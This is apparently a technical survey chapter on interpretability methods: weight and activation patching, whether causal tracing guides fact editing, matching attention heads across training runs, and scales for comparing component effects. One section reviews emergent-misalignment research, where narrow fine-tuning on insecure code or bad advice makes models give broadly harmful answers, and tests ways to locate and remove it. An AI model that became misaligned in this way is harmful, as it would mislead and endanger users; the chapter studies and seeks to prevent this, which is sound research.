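A researcher can test the weights themselves by moving them between models. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy one component's weights from a fine-tuned model into its parent, then run the hybrid on an ordinary prompt. In the two-component model above, this method identifies the MLP block but not the head.

They applied it to instruction following in three pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The six tasks had instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. A whole response is hard to score token by token, so they used an internal measure. They averaged the difference between the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction, which gives a direction $v$ for each task. The score $s(M, x)$ is the cosine similarity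 between model $M$'s stream and $v$, at one chosen layer and position. The effect of component $c$ is

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{s(P^{\,c \leftarrow F}, x) - s(P, x)}{s(F, x) - s(P, x)}\right]$$

where $P$ is the parent, $F$ the fine-tuned model, and $P^{\,c \leftarrow F}$ the parent with $c$'s weights from $F$. This is the fraction recovered, with weights in place of activations. It is a mean of ratios, so small gaps can distort it.

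Sun and colleagues also patched activations between the same models with the same score, and the two methods picked out different components. In their main example, the capital-letters task in the 3-billion-parameter model, activation patching favoured heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured MLP neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The neurons did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons hold the changes made by training, and that the middle heads collect the resulting signal and pass it on.

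They checked this by tracing backwards from the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching to find neurons whose weight changes fed into those heads. On average, weight patching had also directly found 34% to 37% of the neurons traced from a head, depending on the model. This supports the proposed chain from neurons to heads, but perhaps less than it seems to, because both searches favour neurons whose weights changed a lot and would overlap to some extent anyway.

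Weight patching also misses some changes. For each head, Sun and colleagues swapped only the query and output weights, because several heads may share keys and values. Their results for heads therefore leave out any change to the key or value weights, which may make heads look less important than neurons. Testing one component at a time also misses effects that depend on several changes together. Suppose the parent's head multiplies the MLP block's number by 0, and fine-tuning raises that factor to 4 and the number from 1 to 3. The logit difference goes from 0 to 12. Swapping the head's weights alone gives 4, and swapping the MLP block's weights alone gives 0, although two thirds of the final logit difference depends on that block's change.

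Exact weight patching is also slow. Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient estimate, which is attribution patching applied to weights, took 28 seconds. The two methods agreed on 49% of the top 1,000 neurons in this model and 80% in the smallest one.

### Localisation and editing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit facts, on the plausible assumption that a model should be edited where it stores the information to be changed. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model states a new, false fact. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

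Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the reasoning fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one through the MLP layers, in windows of five. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

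The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well the fact can be edited there. The correlation between the two was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers, whereas it should be positive if editing works best where a fact is stored. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

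Tracing added little even in tests that left it much more variance to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variance probably reflects the last layer's failures, and tracing may have had little left to predict. But they also used other editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five with a limit on how far each weight could move, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

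Hase and colleagues object to using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, but not to the method itself. They suggest that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a forward pass, which is a separate question from where to edit. Many layers could supply the same information to the residual stream, and an edit at one of them can override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their objection also applies to studies that confirm a localisation by editing the component they found, because the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere.

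### From a successful patch to a storage site

Transferring a behaviour by patching layer 12 does not by itself show that training stored the behaviour there. Researchers are often tempted to infer this, but the inference depends on four premises, and a successful patch directly supports only part of the first.

1. *The patch transferred this behaviour.* A rise in the metric might come from a general disturbance or from some other effect of fine-tuning, such as a change of style. To check, the researcher can patch from a harmless fine-tune of the same parent and measure unrelated behaviours as well.
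2. *The activations differ because of layer 12's weights.* A patch of the residual stream gives no support for this, since it brings over the effects of all changes up to layer 12. If patching at layer 11 does almost as well, layer 12 added little.
3. *Layer 12's new weights are enough to produce the behaviour.* The test is to put only those weights into the parent. The result can be negative even if the weights matter, because they may need a signal that only the fine-tuned model's earlier layers provide.
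4. *The fine-tuned model needs those weights.* Here the researcher restores the parent's weights in layer 12 of the fine-tuned model and leaves the rest alone. If the behaviour survives, training must have made other changes that can produce it.

If both weight swaps succeed, we can reasonably say that the changes in layer 12 are sufficient to produce the behaviour in the parent and necessary for it in the fine-tuned model. Even then, Hase and colleagues' results suggest that layer 12 may not be the best place to edit.

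### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a case where these distinctions matter for safety. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Presenting the same code as teaching material for a security course largely prevented this. Later researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. If all of these training runs changed the same part of the model, developers could monitor or repair that part.

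Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. With a rank of 32, the correction to a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of about 4.2 million. The researcher chooses in advance which matrices get a correction, and training can change only those. If misalignment still appears when only a few matrices are trainable, changing those matrices is enough to cause it, though unrestricted training might have changed different ones.

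*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA and found three top-ranked heads in common among the medical, financial and sports versions. To test whether the top heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five top heads with those of the base model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. They collected 16 answers to each of nine prompts, and another language model judged which answers were coherent and misaligned.

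| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no intervention | Five top heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and the answers stayed coherent when the selected heads were replaced. For the medical model, though, replacing the selected heads lowered the rate by only 10.6 points more than replacing random ones (95% interval: 1.7 to 20.2).

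The researchers then moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the preference for fixed misaligned responses over aligned ones. The transplants recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the target model's own heads, so the heads have similar effects in all three models. The researchers note that this doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible, because the heads' outputs also reflect changes in earlier layers. Each model was fine-tuned only once, so we don't know how much the top five would vary with another seed.

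### Do separate fine-tunes share a direction?

A shared direction in the residual stream would be useful even if the weight changes differed. To find one, researchers typically subtract a model's average activation on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. They then compare models by the cosine similarity of these directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that directions from different fine-tunes mostly had similarities above 0.8, and described them as convergent.

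Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this depends on the format of the training data. They compared fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models and rewrote some of the advice datasets as code with the same content.

| Model | Fine-tunes compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
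| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing a misalignment direction found in a different model can increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. Removing random directions as well would show whether the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

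Li and colleagues think the data matter because misalignment spreads mainly to similar prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers were less misaligned on prompts that were further from the training data in the parent's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible finding, that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training and evaluation prompts, with moderate to high overlap.

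Other studies do find a connection between code and general misbehaviour, but they compare several directions at once. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the main direction for toxic text strongly resembled the second direction for insecure code, not the first. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, because two directions can lie in the same plane and still be at right angles. Fine-tuning on code and fine-tuning on advice may use some of the same structure in the parent model without moving the activations in the same direction.

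### Preventing misalignment and editing it out

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for that structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the model's activations under the two prompts gave four main directions for each of four subjects, including code. These sets of directions overlapped far more across subjects than random ones would. Nadaf also compared three published fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice. Their activation shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results, since all three fine-tunes used advice data.

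When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Removing the shared directions from the activations of an already fine-tuned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

In another experiment, fine-tuning could change only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and 26.7% of answers were misaligned. Preventing those matrices from changing along the shared directions barely changed the rate (26.6%). This is compatible with the success of removing the same directions from the activations, because a model can still write along a direction even if its weights can't change along it. If training changes a later component's input, the component's existing weights can write more along the blocked direction, just as the unchanged head in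 the first example produced a larger output.

Editing the weights after training also failed. Nadaf removed the shared directions from the trained matrices, then added them to the activations with increasing strength. The edited model became misaligned at the same strength as the unedited one. Nadaf also tried subtracting only the part of the weight change that lay along these directions, but that part was just 0.3% of the change, and removing it didn't help. Training evidently produced the misalignment through other weight directions. Nadaf found some candidates, and restricting them during training reduced misalignment slightly, but Nadaf didn't try editing them afterwards.

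These experiments used one model. The most successful intervention, removing the directions during fine-tuning, also lowered the model's score on the narrow harmful behaviour in its training data from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf measured this behaviour and the broader misalignment with the same alignment ratings, so the two results aren't independent. The intervention may have stopped the misalignment from spreading, or stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all.

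## Matching components between training runs

The studies of emergent misalignment match attention heads across fine-tuned models by layer and head number. This is reasonable when the models were fine-tuned from the same original model, but usually wrong when they started from different random seeds. In that case, researchers first have to find out which heads correspond.

### Why head numbers are arbitrary

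Write $X$ for the input to an attention layer, with one row per token. Each head has four weight matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the layer's output as

$$\text{MHA}(X) = \sum_i \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

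where $d$ is the length of a query vector. The softmax term is the head's attention pattern, and the rest is what the head copies. Renumbering the heads only reorders the terms of this sum. Twelve heads have 12!, or about 479 million, possible orders. Over the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, about $10^{104}$ arrangements of the same heads compute the same function.

Random initialisation does not favour any ordering of the heads within a layer. It draws every head's weights from the same distribution, and training applies the same update rule to each head. Shuffling the heads before training would therefore give the same final model with its heads shuffled. If the same 12-head layer develops one induction head in each of two runs with different seeds, the chance that this head has the same number in both models is 1 in 12.

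Layers, unlike heads, have a fixed order. Layer 5's input includes layer 4's output, so swapping the two would generally change what the model computes. Each layer has only one MLP block, so it needs no matching within the layer, although the neurons inside it can be reordered just as heads can. Even with this fixed order, a function may develop in different layers in different training runs.

Two heads can behave identically but have very different weights, so comparing weights directly is not a reliable way to match heads between training runs. The query and key matrices affect the attention pattern only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, so for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing them with $W_Q M$ and $W_K M^{-\top}$ leaves the pattern unchanged. (The position encodings of many recent models restrict the choice of $M$.) The value and output matrices can likewise be changed together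 without changing the head's output.

Li and Shen also show that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's function if the weights that read from it and write to it are rotated too. There is therefore no reason to expect models trained from different seeds to store the same information along the same direction. Patching activations from a parent model into its fine-tuned descendant makes sense because both use the parent's directions. A patch between models from different seeds has no clear meaning until the researcher aligns their residual streams.

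### When the index is a good guide

Fine-tuning doesn't reorder the heads, but the evidence that they also keep their functions comes from a few models and tasks. In the fine-tuned models that Chhabra et al. and Prakash et al. studied, the original heads mostly kept their functions, but additional heads also contributed. Comparing only the heads identified in the parent model would therefore miss part of the fine-tuned mechanism.

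A researcher can check that head indices still match after fine-tuning by comparing each head in the parent model with every head in the same layer of the fine-tuned model, for instance by their attention patterns on the same prompts. The closest match should be the head with the same index.

A head's role can change over long training even though its number stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, the researchers scored edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. They then measured how strongly each head in the circuit did particular jobs. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor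 head, which raised the logit of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this role late in training, as head 11.0 took it on. Performance on the tasks hardly changed during these shifts.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the researchers divided the indirect object circuit into three steps. Heads that detect repetition inform the S-inhibition heads, these steer the name movers, and the name movers write to the logits together with copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of names already in the text. For each step they used path patching to measure

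$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the named heads' path to the receiver}}{\text{effect of ablating all paths to that receiver}}$$

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shifts when heads exchanged roles. The researchers chose the heads again at each checkpoint, partly by testing for the expected functions, but this didn't guarantee a high share, because other components could have accounted for most of a step. Still, when the share is 50%, unidentified components account for the other half of the step, and those may have changed.

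The three-step algorithm also appeared in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the circuits differed. For example, the larger models' circuits included duplicate token heads, which the Pythia-160M circuit lacked. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.60 to 0.90 across four tasks. Matching each component of a small model's circuit to one in a larger model would therefore leave some of the larger circuit unmatched.

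Biderman and colleagues conclude from such results that a claim about one numbered component is at the wrong level of description, because it captures a detail of one model instead of something stable. Researchers still need the number to locate the component and intervene on it within a single checkpoint.

### Five ways for components to correspond

Trott proposes five axes along which components in two models can correspond. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across brains by properties such as function, timing and connections. The third column shows how each axis applies to heads that attend to the previous token.

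| Axis | What the two components have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | Each attends mostly to the token before the current one |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Each is halfway through its model |
| Development | They appear at a similar point in training | Each forms after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | They interact with other components in similar ways | Each supplies an induction head in a later layer |
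| Configuration | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry | Each occupies the same region of weight space |

Trott considers function the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary axis. He argues that the other four are still useful because two circuits with the same function may differ in informative ways, such as when they form, and because agreement on several axes makes it more credible that the circuits are the same.

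Correctly matched heads can share a function and still have opposite effects on performance. Copy suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they lower the logit of the right name. They help in the Pythia models, where both names already have high logits by the time these heads act, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

### Consistent timing and varying position

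Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is its average attention to the preceding token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$.

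The highest score in each model rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, regardless of seed. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in these scores. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The correlation between the trajectories of two models averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, since any two curves that stay flat, rise at about the same step and then level off will correlate highly. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so smaller differences in timing could go unnoticed.

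The position of the heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter models, which have six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, counting from one. Trott's results on position also changed when he used a different measure of previous-token attention, while his results on timing didn't. He measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that heads in different runs have the same effect on the models' predictions.

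*Start Making Sense(s)* found the same pattern in heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", the first word shows that the lamb is meat, so the researchers looked for heads that attend from "lamb" back to "marinated". Across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to these clarifying words changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to them most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Comparing only layer 3 would therefore make the function seem to be missing from about half of the models.

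Similar timing is weak evidence that two heads correspond, because many heads and abilities develop at about the same time. PolyPythias, the paper that introduced these seeds, found that accuracy on several tasks also starts to improve at around step 1,000. Induction heads, name movers and successor heads all emerge in the Pythia models within a few billion tokens of that point, so a head that forms at step 1,000 could be any of these.

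PolyPythias runs with different seeds differ in their batches as well as their initial weights, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. *Start Making Sense(s)* describes the sequence of batches as identical across seeds. One therefore can't attribute the difference between layer 3 and layer 4 to the initial weights alone. The 410-million-parameter runs with seeds 3 and 4 also had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual final accuracy. Researchers should report these two runs separately, since they may not represent ordinary variation between seeds.

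### Matching heads one to one

The most direct way to match heads by function is to score every head on the same tests and pair the heads with the most similar scores. Suppose models A and B each have three heads in layer 5. The tests measure how much attention each head gives to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, and to the token after that copy. The last column shows the head's effect on some behaviour, which is not used for matching.

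| Head | Previous token | Earlier copy | Token after the copy | Effect in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| A 5.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| A 5.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| B 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| B 5.1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| B 5.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

For each pair of heads, we add up the absolute differences on the three tests. A 5.1 and B 5.1 differ by 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 1.35, while A 5.1 and B 5.0 differ by only 0.10. Of the six ways to pair all the heads, the best matches A 5.0 with B 5.1, A 5.1 with B 5.0, and A 5.2 with B 5.2, for a total difference of 0.40. Pairing by number gives a total of 3.00 and would make the effect of head 5.1 appear to fall from 1.2 logits to 0.2, although the induction head's effect is nearly the same in both models (1.2 and 1.1). With more heads, the Hungarian algorithm finds the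 best pairing without trying every one.

Researchers who merge separately trained models into one have to solve the same problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) distinguishes matching by activations, by weights, and by training the alignment itself. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) uses activations. It correlates the outputs of every pair of heads, finds the best reordering of the numbers inside each pair, and then chooses the best pairing of heads. Li and Shen use weights, after rotating model B's residual stream to fit model A's. To avoid the ambiguity of individual matrices, they compare products:

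$$C_{ij} = \big\|W^A_{Q,i}W^{A\top}_{K,i} - W^B_{Q,j}W^{B\top}_{K,j}\big\|^2 + \big\|W^A_{V,i}W^A_{O,i} - W^B_{V,j}W^B_{O,j}\big\|^2$$

Here the $B$ matrices have already been rotated, and the best pairing has the lowest total cost. Li and Shen then trained further transformations of both models, keeping the pairing of heads fixed. At 160 million parameters, averaging the weights of two aligned models barely raised the loss on ordinary text, although averaging separately trained models without aligning them first usually damages performance badly. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between such models is a difference in arrangement. But it doesn't show that each pair of heads is correctly matched, because Li and Shen trained the transformations to make the averaged model work.

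Bali and colleagues match by attention patterns, which don't depend on the residual stream's coordinates, since both models process the same tokens. For each head $i$ in one model, they find the head $j$ in the same layer of the other with the most similar pattern on average:

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_i(p),\,B_j(p)\big)$$

where $P$ is a set of prompts and $A_i(p)$ and $B_j(p)$ are the two heads' patterns on prompt $p$. Two heads in the first model can have the same best match, so this isn't a one-to-one pairing. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the hardest to match. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles weight decay separately, made heads easier to match in deeper models, with almost no change in performance. The quality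 of a match may therefore differ between training recipes.

Two heads can have high similarity without being counterparts. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the same layer resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle layers. A head that resembles many others will have a good match in another model even if no particular head there is its counterpart. Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, partly because the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree on it, and that agreement counts for less in a longer prompt. If every token in two heads attends to a single token, and the heads agree only on the first token, their similarity is 0.20 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token one. Heads with the same attention pattern may also copy different information, which this measure doesn't capture.

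### Heads without a counterpart

Components don't always match one-to-one between training runs. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) trained a summarisation model from two seeds, and only one of the two resulting models had a head that focused on locations. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), some seeds of a small transformer developed one induction head and one previous-token head, and others developed two of each. A procedure that has to pair every head will match the extra induction head with something unrelated. To prevent this, a researcher can set a maximum difference between paired heads and leave a head unmatched if no other head is close enough.

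Another solution is to compare whole classes of heads. Suppose model A has one induction head with an effect of 1.2 logits, and model B has two with 0.6 each. One-to-one matching would show the effect halving, although the total is the same in both models if the effects add up. Since heads can compensate for one another, it is safer to ablate all the induction heads in each model together and compare the joint effects. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* summed the heads' scores for each job over the circuit, which showed when a job emerged even if the heads doing it changed. Those sums measure how strongly the heads perform a job, but not how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

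Researchers can also match layers between models of different depths by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 5 of 8 has a relative depth of 0.625 and corresponds roughly to layer 15 of 24. When Bali and colleagues mapped the activations of heads from models of different sizes, heads at similar relative depths clustered together. This measure is coarse in small models. Layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-14M are a sixth of the model's depth apart, so it is better to compare ranges of layers there, such as the middle third. The same applies to MLP blocks.

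### Avoiding circular matches

If a researcher pairs heads because they attend to the same tokens, the similarity of their attention proves nothing, because the selection alone can produce high similarity. For example, if similarity scores were pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 12 candidates would score 12/13, or about 0.92, on average. Matching by effect size would be worse for comparing training runs, because it pairs heads with similar effects and so hides the differences the researcher wants to measure.

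Researchers can match components on one set of evidence and test the match on another. The simplest way is to test on separate prompts, preferably of a different kind, where two heads that are counterparts should still behave alike. *Start Making Sense(s)* shows why the kind of prompt matters. In the main Pythia-14M model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the word before an ambiguous noun. The researchers then inserted words between that word and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun. A researcher using only the original sentences could easily have matched the first head in one seed with a head like the second in another.

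A stronger test of a match uses a different measure from the one used to find it. After choosing the two heads by their attention, the researchers disabled them by setting their query and key matrices to zero, and did the same to two other heads in layer 3 as a control. They then measured how well the model's internal representations predicted people's judgements of whether an ambiguous word had related meanings in two sentences. Disabling the chosen heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the intact model's score than disabling the controls. The researchers didn't repeat the ablations on the other seeds, so the heads in layers 3 and 4 have been shown to correspond in attention and timing, but not yet in causal effect.

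Trott's axes suggest further tests of this kind. A researcher who has matched two previous-token heads by their attention can use path patching to check whether each feeds into an induction head in its own model. It also helps to run the matching procedure on two models that shouldn't match, such as a trained model and an untrained one with the same architecture. If the matched heads look almost as similar there, the similarity between the trained models isn't evidence that their heads correspond. Once the matches have passed such tests, the researcher should keep them fixed while measuring effects, so that the results don't influence the matching.

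## Putting effects from different training runs on one scale

After matching a head in one model with its counterpart in another, a researcher can compare their effects by subtraction, but the result depends on the units. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one parent model with two recipes to produce models A and B. In each model, the researcher overwrites the same head's output with its value on the corrupted prompt and records how far the logit difference drops.

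| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between clean and corrupted prompts | 8 logits | 2 logits |
| Effect of the head | 2 logits | 1 logit |
| Standard deviation of the effects of all 144 heads | 0.2 logits | 0.25 logits |

The head's effect is twice as large in A as in B when measured in logits (2 compared with 1), but half as large when measured as a fraction of the gap (0.25 compared with 0.5). If effects simply add up, the other components supply 6 logits in A and 1 logit in B. The head therefore makes up a larger fraction of the gap in B because the other components' effect is proportionally much smaller there. Researchers don't seem to have an agreed standard for which comparison to report.

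### What differs besides the mechanism

A and B differ most obviously in how strong the behaviour is. Fine-tuning can make the behaviour several times stronger while the original heads keep their roles, as it did in Chhabra and colleagues' GPT-2 models.

Training can also change the scale of all the logits together, for example by enlarging the final output matrix, without changing the components' relative contributions. Researchers can check whether scale explains a difference between two models by testing whether logit differences on unrelated tasks have changed by the same factor.

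The size of the activations matters because the final normalisation rescales the residual stream. If a head writes the same vector in two models, it changes the logits less in the model whose residual stream has the larger norm.

Two training runs can have the same gap but different baselines on the corrupted prompts. For example, logit differences of 1 and −1 give a gap of 2, and so do 5 and 3, but the model changes which name it prefers only in the first case.

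Models of different sizes also have different numbers of components, and a measure that depends on this number can show a trend for that reason alone. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* when they studied sparse features, which are directions that a separately trained network picks out in a model's activations. Their measure of how unevenly these features were connected had a denominator tied to the number of available features, which made the measure appear to follow a scaling law. The trend disappeared when they used measures that didn't depend on that number.

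### Six candidate scales

Here $e$ is the head's effect, $g$ is the model's own gap, $g_0$ is a shared reference gap, and $\bar{e}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all heads' effects. The table assumes that the parent's gap was 4 logits and that the other heads' effects are roughly normally distributed around zero.

| Scale | Formula | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | $e$ | 2 | 1 | How many logits depend on the head? |
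| Fraction of own gap | $e/g$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | What share of this model's behaviour depends on it? |
| Fraction of a shared gap | $e/g_0$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | How large is the effect next to the parent's behaviour? |
| Share of summed absolute effects | $\lvert e\rvert / \sum_j \lvert e_j\rvert$ | 14% | 4% | How much of all the heads' measured influence belongs to this one? |
| z-score among components | $(e-\bar{e})/s$ | 10 | 4 | How unusual is the effect in this model? |
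| Rank | Position when sorted by $\lvert e\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | How many heads have a larger effect? |

The raw effect is the difference between two readings, so it cancels only a constant preference for one answer. If one model simply has larger logits than another, comparing their raw effects doesn't show whether their mechanisms differ.

Dividing a head's effect by the model's own gap cancels any factor common to all the model's logits. If B were A with every logit divided by four, the head's effect in B would be 0.5 and the fraction would be 0.25 in both models. The head's actual effect in B is 1, so scale alone can't explain the difference. However, the fraction can also change because of other components. If the other components of A contributed 4 fewer logits in total, the head's fraction would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 even though the head still supplied 2 logits. The fraction is also unstable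 when the gap is small.

Raw effects and fractions also lead to different conclusions in real models. Xu ablated the four first-layer heads from the code-word experiment at three checkpoints of the same training run.

| Training step | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the four heads | Drop in percentage points | Drop as a share of intact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98.2% | 39.6% | 58.6 | 60% |
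| 4,000 | 84.3% | 15.1% | 69.2 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 17.3% | 82.2 | 83% |

The model's dependence on these heads grew between steps 4,000 and 10,000 if we measure the drop in accuracy in points, but stayed about the same if we measure the drop as a share of the model's accuracy.

To compare effects across models, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average gain from an intervention by the average gain from a much larger one, rather than by the full gap. After every remaining layer, the larger intervention replaces the final prompt token's activations with those from the correct prompt. A score of 1 means that the two interventions produced the same average gain. The model may still behave differently than it would on the correct prompt, because it can attend to the rest of the corrupted prompt when generating later answer tokens.

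Dividing every run's effect by a shared gap, such as the parent's, changes the units but not the comparison between runs, so A's effect is still twice B's. This scale is useful for showing several tasks together, because it cancels differences in the tasks' typical gaps. It has the same weakness as the raw effect, and it is no use if the parent didn't show the behaviour. Models trained from different seeds have no parent, so a researcher would have to divide by something like their average gap, and adding another model would then change every result.

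The share of summed absolute effects also cancels a common factor, and its denominator doesn't vanish when helpful and harmful heads offset each other. In the example, the other 143 heads' absolute effects add up to about 13 logits in A and 27 in B. Some of that total may be measurement noise, which can't cancel in a sum of absolute values. The share also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, and it may depend on the strength of the behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest edges held a smaller share of the summed absolute scores on prompts with smaller gaps, and the same could happen in a training run with a weaker behaviour.

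A z-score among components cancels both a common factor and a common shift in the effects. Its main fault is that it measures how far a head's effect is from the average relative to the spread across heads, which can have little to do with the size of the effect. If one head has an effect and the other 143 have none, the head's z-score is $\sqrt{143}$, or about 12, whether its effect is 2 logits or 0.002. This is the highest value possible with 144 heads, while the maximum with 1,024 heads is about 32. A large effect also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. In A, the head with an effect of 2 logits accounts for over two thirds of the variance among the heads.

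Any scale that uses other components as its reference depends on which components the researcher chooses and which summary statistic they use. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared the 24 heads in layer 39 of a model with 72 heads in three other layers by how far they shifted their attention towards a passage. The largest shift in layer 39 was 4.5 times the median shift of the 72 heads, but the ratio was 1.90 between the two groups' medians and 1.16 between their maximums.

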